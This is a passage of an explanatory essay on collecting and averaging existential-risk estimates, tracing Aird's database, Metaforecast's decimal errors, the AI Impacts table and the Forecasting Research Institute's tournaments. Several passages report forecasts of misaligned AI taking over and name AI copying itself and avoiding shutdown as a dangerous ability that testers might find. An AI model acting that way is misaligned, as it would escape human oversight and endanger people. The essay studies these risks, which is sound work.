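The geometric mean depends on ratios, so very low estimates lower it sharply. If MacAskill's and Metaculus's figures had been 0.001% instead of 1.25%, the median would not have changed and the mean would have fallen only to 17.9%, but the geometric mean would have fallen to about 2%. A single estimate of zero would make it zero. The geometric mean also hides high estimates, since a reader who saw only the 11% would not guess that one of the figures was over 50%.

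These averages don't show that the highest estimate is about 40 times the lowest, or that the estimates concern different events. Rees was writing about the survival of present civilisation, and Simpson about global catastrophe. Without those two, the mean falls to 12.7% and the median to 11.9%. The estimates are also based on different assumptions about prevention. Ord allowed for a growing effort to reduce the risks, whereas Beard and colleagues, whose appendix includes six of the eight estimates, generally assume that efforts stay at about their level at the time. The eight estimates are also not fully independent, because Leslie, Wells and Simpson all drew on the doomsday argument.

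The annotator also gave each source a "subjective quality weighting" of 10 for the 2008 survey, 3 for Metaculus and 1 for each of the rest. The 18.2% mean doesn't use these weights. Applying them gives 17.5%, but puts more than half the weight on the 2008 survey, whose influence Aird had wanted to reduce.

### Could the database do harm?

Aird collected the objections himself in *Aggregating & inferring from x-risk estimates*, a set of slides for a later talk. Poor estimates may lead to poor conclusions, and a database of numbers may give one kind of evidence too much influence. It could spread the anchoring and information cascades it was supposed to prevent. It could also overstate how much people agree, because some estimates are not independent, or how much they disagree, because some are low quality. Aird's colleague David Kristoffersson had raised a similar worry in 2020, that weak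 estimates might swamp better ones.

A database of such estimates could also harm the reputations of the people behind it. Aird imagined critics accusing them of "arrogantly & naively trying to quantify the unknowable", or of taking the offhand forecasts of bloggers and cranks seriously. Critics might also complain that a low figure for nuclear war encourages complacency. Even a harmless database might not be worth the effort, because it takes a long time to build, is unappealing to use, and often does not address what people really disagree about.

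The annotated copy contains clear examples of hedge drift. Leslie's "at or above 30%" became exactly 30%, and Rees's "no better than fifty-fifty" became 50%. The Metaculus forecasts had a median of 1% and a mean of 8%, but the calculation used only the median. Using the mean would raise the geometric mean of the odds from 11% to 14%. Ord had asked readers not to treat his numbers as precise, yet his "about one in six" became an annual risk of 0.19%. These changes all happened in a single step, while Aird's notes and caveats were still on the same sheet.

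Aird replied that critics should compare the database with what would exist without it. He accepted that it might be worse than having no public estimates. But he thought that without it, people would still quote one set of figures as if it were definitive, which was probably worse for both anchoring and reputation. He added that the database might be a step towards a larger set of more careful and independent estimates, which could justify it even if it did slight harm at first.

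This is a good answer to the worry about anchoring, as long as people look at the whole list. It helps less with poor inputs, since a number somebody made up on the spot gets the same kind of cell as one that took months to work out. Readers may also turn the list back into a single figure by quoting the 18.2% average, which may seem more trustworthy than the 19% from the 2008 survey because it appears to draw on eight sources.

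### The nuclear database

Aird tried to fix some of these problems in his 2021 database of nuclear risk estimates. His older spreadsheet mostly records each estimate as its author gave it. In the nuclear database, he extrapolated from the original figures to get many estimates for each of a few key questions, such as the yearly probability of any nuclear conflict. He wanted readers to see his method and assumptions, so they could tell which part of a number came from the source and which part came from him.

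In his slides, Aird also warned against several common mistakes in combining estimates: mixing different periods or outcomes, giving weaker sources equal weight, and relying only on the arithmetic mean of the probabilities. He suggested weighting the sources and showing several averages along with measures of the estimates' spread. He was unsure whether his extrapolations were sensible, and whether he should multiply whole ranges of possible values rather than single best guesses, which leave out the uncertainty in each step.

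Freitas Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, used similar tools to estimate the risk of a major AI disaster from dozens or hundreds of reference classes (groups of comparable cases). He reported the lowest and highest results alongside weighted arithmetic and geometric means. He replaced any probability of 0 or 1 with the next most extreme value, which prevents a single zero from making the geometric mean zero. The weights were partly intuitive, so this kind of summary still depends on the judgement of whoever makes it.

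The median of Aird's extrapolated estimates for nuclear war's contribution to existential risk by 2100 was 1.58%. In August 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute listed it beside earlier forecasts and the results of its own 2022 tournament. Aird's figure was the highest, followed by the 2008 survey's 1%, while the tournament's figures fell between 0.07% and 0.6%. The institute noted that each forecast was for a slightly different outcome, and several covered only extinction, which would make them lower. But Ord's 0.1% covers all existential catastrophes from nuclear war over a period 20 years longer, and is still only about a sixteenth of Aird's figure.

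## What has been built on it, and how are AI risk estimates gathered now?

Aird intended the database to be a "living document" that anyone interested in reducing existential risk could help build. Much of the later work happened elsewhere, as people copied his entries into their own projects. Other researchers collected new estimates by asking many people the same question.

### A risk of 4,150%

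Metaforecast is a search engine for forecasts, which it gathers from prediction markets and forecasting websites. By March 2021 it also included estimates from Aird's database. Each entry needed a single probability, but many of Aird's were ranges, so Metaforecast's developers chose one number to stand for each range. In one stored version, these AI entries differ from Aird's:

| Estimator | Aird's entry | Stored number | Difference |
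|---|---|---|---|
| Pamlin and Armstrong, 2015 | 0–10% | 5% | Midpoint |
| Stuart Armstrong, 2014 | 33, 40 or 50% | 40% | Middle figure |
| Stuart Armstrong, 2020 | 5–30% | 17.5% | Midpoint |
| Ben Garfinkel | 0.1–1% | 5.5% | Ten times the midpoint |
| Paul Christiano | ~10% | 1% | A tenth of the original |
| Jaan Tallinn | 33–50% | 4,150% | A hundred times the midpoint |

The last three contain misplaced decimal points. The file lists the midpoint of Tallinn's range, 41.5%, as 41.5 instead of 0.415. It therefore gives the chance of no catastrophe, calculated as one minus that number, as minus 4,050%.

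*Fixed typos* (NunoSempere, 2021), a code update of 16 March, corrected Tallinn's figure to 41.5% but left the errors in Christiano's figure, which stayed at 1%, and Garfinkel's. Those errors are harder to notice because both numbers are possible, but they do more harm. Garfinkel, one of the least worried people in the database, appeared slightly more worried than the respondents to the 2008 and 2017 surveys, who gave 5%. Christiano appeared much less worried than those respondents.

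Metaforecast stored Christiano's estimate with the decimal point in the wrong place, as a 1% chance of "yes" and a 99% chance of "no". The yes/no format was also misleading, because he had estimated a loss of expected value rather than the chance of an event.

The correct midpoints also lost information. Pamlin and Armstrong's range started at zero, but its midpoint of 5% looks like agreement with the surveys. In the database's other categories, Leslie's "at or above 30%" became 30%, as it had in the annotated copy of Aird's spreadsheet. From the same row of that spreadsheet, a Metaculus forecast of human extinction, Metaforecast used the mean of 8%, while the annotator used the median of 1%.

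A careful user could still catch these problems, because when NunoSempere tidied the descriptions, he removed Aird's original figure only where it matched the stored number. Christiano's entry therefore still showed "~10%" beside the stored 1%. The quality ratings were less help, because all the AI entries from Aird's first sheet got two stars, whether they came from Ord's book or from a remark in an interview. According to *Introducing Metaforecast*, the site gave forecasts one to five stars based on volunteers' judgements of each platform, the number of forecasts and, for prediction markets, how easy it was to trade.

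### A newer list from AI Impacts

The editors of the AI Impacts table, which credits Aird, last changed it on 1 December 2023 and describe it as an early draft that may contain errors. It has 25 estimates from 15 people, including several who were not among the AI entries known from 2020 and 2021:

| Estimator | Year | Event | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scott Aaronson, computer scientist | 2023 | The race to build generative AI plays a central part in human extinction | 2% |
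| Katja Grace of AI Impacts | 2023 | A bad future because AI with bad goals controls most thinking work | 19% |
| Peter Wildeford, forecaster | 2023 | Existential catastrophe, by several routes | 22% |
| Eli Lifland, forecaster | 2022 | Misaligned AI takes over this century | 35% |
| Andrew Critch, AI safety researcher | 2023 | Humanity does not survive the next 50 years | 80% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky, AI safety researcher | 2022 | Artificial general intelligence kills "literally everyone" | ~100% |

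The table marks each person's most recent estimate, which Aird's early versions did not do. This is useful for Carlsmith, who doubled his figure for the same event, but it can mislead when the question changes too. Shlegeris gave 50% for existential catastrophe from AI in 2020 and 25% for an "AI coup" in 2023. Grace gave 7% for AI destroying the world and later 19% for a bad future of a particular kind. Neither change shows that the person became more or less worried.

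Marks like these also go out of date. The table still gives Christiano's 10% from 2019 as his latest estimate, but he published a new set in April 2023. He put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, the chance that most humans die because of one at 11%, and the chance that humanity somehow irreversibly ruins its future within ten years of building powerful AI at 46%. People could quote any of these three figures as his p(doom), the informal name for a person's probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.

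Aird and ofer had wanted a risk estimate for each level of effort, and Adam Gleave's entries come closest to that. He gave a 60–70% chance of significant harm with no work on AI safety, 30–40% with a typical amount, and 10–20% in the best case. On those figures, good safety work could reduce the risk by about 50 percentage points.

AI Impacts also separates two ways of reaching a total. Carlsmith multiplied the probabilities of six steps. Wildeford listed 13 possible outcomes for the century and added up the five that involve a catastrophe from AI:

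- An unaligned AI takes control of the world (13%).
- AI is broadly aligned with human values, but people cause a catastrophe by abusing animals or digital minds (7%).
- A group of people uses AI to take over the world (4%).
- An unaligned AI kills everyone (1%).
- A group of people uses AI to take over and kills everyone in the process (0.2%).

These add up to 25.2%, and Wildeford later lowered his total to 22%. About 11 percentage points of the original total come from people misusing AI or treating other minds badly, dangers that Carlsmith's six steps leave out. The choice of method can also affect the total, because each extra step in a chain lowers it by multiplying it by a number below one, while each extra outcome on a list adds to it.

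### Other uses

When *Existential risk from AI survey results* appeared in 2021, Aird compared the survey's medians with the figures in his database and found the medians notably higher than ten others, including Ord's and the 2008 survey's. He warned readers to be very cautious about the comparison because the questions differed.

In 2022 a web developer used Aird's database to help build an interactive tree of humanity's possible futures, meant as an alternative to the Doomsday Clock, which gives no probability. The tree's main numbers came from Metaculus, but the developer called the database "crucial" for a separate page of other people's estimates. A commenter pointed out that the tree showed only the risk of losing 10% or 95% of the world's population by 2100. The chance of losing 95% is an upper limit on the chance of extinction, but not on existential risk, since a permanent dictatorship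 could leave most people alive.

A forum user called Froolow was planning an essay for a contest run by the Future Fund, a grant-maker, and found that people mostly forecast when advanced AI would arrive and how likely it was to cause a catastrophe. Froolow wanted estimates for the steps in between, such as whether anyone can solve the alignment problem or how long people could contain a misaligned AI, but few people had made them. Carlsmith's was the only complete chain of such estimates Froolow had found. The database seemed to hold many more estimates of single steps, most of which Froolow would never have found otherwise, though it lacked some from Metaculus.

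The finished essay, Bates's *Dissolving AI Risk*, argues for spending less effort on questions like when people will create AI and more on the steps that follow. Bates thought the best early way to tell a low-risk world from a high-risk one was to ask whether alignment turns out to be easy. He cautioned that the essay's most striking results depend on particular assumptions about how the steps fit together.

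*Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* (NunoSempere, 2026), a forum post from July 2026, has a weaker connection to the database. It contains what NunoSempere called "very old work" on how much a donor should pay to reduce existential risk. He assumed that donors had $3–15 billion and faced a total risk of 7–30%, and calculated the price at which they could remove all of it. At the midpoints of both ranges, $9 billion divided by 18.5 percentage points is about $4.9 million per hundredth of a percentage point. His calculation with the full ranges gave an average of $5.4 million.

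The 7–30% was his own guess, and he mentioned the database only as a way to replicate it. But the price depends heavily on which estimate is used. With MacAskill's 1% for total risk, the same $9 billion would allow $90 million per hundredth of a percentage point.

### One question for many people

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute tried to avoid mismatched questions by running the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June to October, 169 people forecast a set of clearly defined disasters. Eighty of them were superforecasters, generalists with a record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts, and 89 were experts, about 30 of them in AI. They worked through four stages, first alone and then in teams, and could win prizes for explaining their reasoning well.

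No one could wait until 2100 to reward accuracy, so the institute used "reciprocal scoring" for the long-range questions. Each participant also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and scored well by getting close. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these medians:

| Event caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
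| More than 10% of humans die within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Fewer than 5,000 humans remain | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

Everyone answered the same question, so the eightfold gap between their estimates of extinction by 2100 is a real disagreement. The figures are harder to compare with Ord's 10%, which has a later deadline and also includes catastrophes short of extinction.

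Superforecasters and experts still gave AI the largest share when asked how to divide an extra $10,000 or the time of 100 new researchers. The superforecasters put nuclear war first only when they imagined a world with no existing spending and had $50 billion to allocate. Hadshar suggests that they saw AI as underfunded, even though they thought nuclear weapons were about twice as likely to kill a tenth of humanity by 2100.

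People who predicted others' answers well tended to give lower risk estimates. The top fifth of the AI experts had a median of 0.24% for extinction by 2100, compared with 3% for all the AI experts, but that top fifth was only five people. The superforecasters' advantage in this scoring also came from predicting one another's answers, which may only show that they form a small community and talk a lot.

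Hadshar's comparison of the results with earlier forecasts miscopies Fodor's estimate for AI as 0.0005%, a hundredth of the 0.05% in Aird's database. AI Impacts correctly gives it as 0.0005, because its table uses probabilities between 0 and 1. Somebody probably added a percent sign to a number in that form.

### Eight weeks of argument

The tournament did not establish why the two sides disagreed. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics. The worried group were all experts. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and others in effective altruism had recommended them. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. Over eight weeks the two groups read, argued and looked for questions whose answers by 2030 would change their minds.

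The worried group's median estimate for an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 started at 25% and ended at 20%, while the sceptics' went from 0.1% to 0.12%. Some participants changed their estimates for reasons unrelated to the discussions. The organisers chose people because they disagreed, so the medians don't show how common either view is among experts or forecasters.

The definition was stricter than the usual one. Jhrosenberg, one of the organisers, said in a forum comment that it covered extinction and "unrecoverable collapse". For a collapse to count, the world's population would have to stay below a million, or its yearly output below $1 trillion, for at least a million years, so even a permanent worldwide dictatorship over billions of people would not qualify.

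Each side could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not seem to explain the gap. They also largely agreed that powerful AI was likely to arrive. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically important thinking tasks, and the worried group gave 88%. But the worried group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

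The two sides were much closer over a thousand years. The worried group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being. The longer period is only part of the reason the estimates were closer, because this question also covered a broader range of outcomes.

They also started from different assumptions. The sceptics expected the world to change slowly, as usual, and distrusted arguments with many steps. The worried group started from the fact that many large animals died out after humans arrived. One commenter on the results argued that if a long argument fails to move intelligent people with good forecasting records, it is probably not good enough. Another replied that anyone who predicts a break with history has to explain why it will happen, which takes several steps, while a sceptic can point to the past. Both points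 are reasonable. The second explains why the worried group needs long arguments, but it doesn't show that those arguments are right.

One of the best questions the participants found was whether independent testers would find by 2030 that AI has dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Even learning that answer should close only about 5% of the gap on average, or 1.2 points out of 22.7 for a typical pair of participants. In a related project, the institute interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters to find more revealing questions. Eight superforecasters then judged how much they would learn from each answer about extinction by 2100. On average, the new questions that would be settled in 2030 were nine times as informative as popular AI questions from two forecasting websites.

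### Personal figures and public lists

People also still publish their own estimates. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk*, a post on the EA Forum, gives a 50% chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 and 1% for engineered pandemics. Its author calls the figures "poorly-thought-out" and trusts Ord's estimates more than those of any forecasting platform or expert survey.

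Some lists of public figures' opinions supply a probability where the person gave none. The website *What's the risk of AI causing human extinction?* lists Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, as considering extinction "very unlikely". Its editors inferred this from his remark that talk of existential risk had been a "completely bonkers distraction". Suleyman could think that and still put the risk at 1%, or at one in a million. Aird had left the estimate blank for Tipler's similarly vague remark.

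### Have the forecasters been right?

Some of the tournament's shorter-range questions have now been resolved. According to a machine-written summary in Longterm Wiki's *XPT (Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament)*, the superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance of AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in 2025. The summary also describes the experts as 2.5 times as accurate as the superforecasters on AI benchmarks, though the ratio depends heavily on how one measures accuracy.

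Superforecasters built their track record mainly on short-term questions about geopolitics and economics. As Hadshar notes, there is limited evidence that their accuracy extends to technical subjects such as AI, or to forecasts over many decades.

The Olympiad forecast was about how fast AI improves, so a forecaster could get it wrong and still be right about the danger. But the superforecasters' miss is some reason to think their risk estimates were too low by their own reasoning. Hadshar reports that in a survey after the tournament, the superforecasters who replied raised their median for extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1% when they assumed that artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070. That is well below the 6% that the AI experts gave on the same assumption.

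Humanity's survival so far is almost no evidence about whether the AI experts or the superforecasters are right, and after an extinction nobody would be left to compare the forecasts. The experts' median implies a 99.98% chance that humanity avoids extinction from AI by 2030, and the superforecasters' median implies a 99.9999% chance, so reaching 2030 would favour the superforecasters by a factor of only about 1.0002. Reaching 2100 would favour them by a factor of about 1.03 (0.9962/0.97).
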